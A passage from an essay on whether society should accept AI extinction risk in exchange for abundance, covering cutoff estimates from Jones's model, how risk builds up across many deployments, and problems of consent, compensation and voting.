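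In the baseline model, where AI only makes people richer, the cutoff of 4.9% is above Jones's benchmark, about equal to the survey's lower median, and far below the AI Futures Project's figure. But the comparison is weak, partly because only Jones's figure is specifically for extinction. The estimates also cover different periods, depend on how much safety work the forecasters expected, and are not based on observed frequencies.

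A forecast of the total risk from AI also combines the risks that many separate decisions add. Suppose five companies each plan to deploy an AI that adds a 2% extinction risk. Each could argue that its own risk is below 4.9%, but together they would create a risk of almost 10%, and the fifth AI might add very little to the abundance that the first four had already brought. The AI Futures Project gives the example of limiting each company to a 1% risk per month. A company at this limit for 18 months would create a 17% risk, and three such companies with independent risks would create a 42% risk. This is another reason to limit the cumulative risk from all deployments.

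The cutoffs are doubtful too, because the planner in Jones's model treats a 10% chance of extinction like the death of 10% of people. If we count extinction as twice as bad, the baseline cutoff falls from 4.9% to 2.5%, and the cutoff with half a percentage point of extra population growth falls from 29% to 17%. Risk estimates and cutoffs are both uncertain enough that a proposal shouldn't go ahead just because its estimated risk is slightly below the cutoff.

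### Who may take the gamble

Even a favourable calculation doesn't give anyone the right to risk other people's lives. Governments allow some risks without everyone's consent, such as those from road traffic, but people can partly avoid these risks, and courts can compensate victims or their families. Nobody could avoid the risk from an AI that might kill everyone, and if it did, there would be nobody left to compensate.

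Compensating Americans in advance for a 1% risk of death would cost $100,000 each at $10 million per life, which is more than a year's GDP per person. With γ = 2, someone with average American consumption would need 46% more consumption for life to accept a 5% chance of immediate death, and triple their current consumption to accept 10%. Above 14%, no amount of consumption would be enough, though a much longer life might be.

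Leaving the decision to AI companies would make a reckless choice more likely, because the most risk-tolerant leader could decide for everyone. If ten companies could deploy a dangerous AI, and each independently had a 5% chance of judging the risk acceptable, the chance that at least one went ahead would be about 40%. Company leaders would also receive far more of the profits than the public, while sharing the danger with 8 billion others. Jones describes these effects on others as huge and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

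A vote would be fairer, but a simple majority could still impose a large risk on everyone who voted against it. Poor or elderly voters might reasonably accept risks that rich or young voters would reject, and a national vote would leave out most of the people in danger. Häggström's demand for a solid majority of the world's population addresses some of these problems, but no existing institution could hold such a vote.

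Consent also conflicts with the total view's reasons for accepting large risks. In the rich case, almost all of the 91% cutoff comes from the 90 billion people whom AI would add. They can't vote, and they will never exist if society does without AI. A total utilitarian could argue that voters should consider them anyway, but the people who would die if the gamble failed are alive now. A government that overruled them for the sake of people who might never exist would need a much stronger justification than a disputed criterion and a population forecast.
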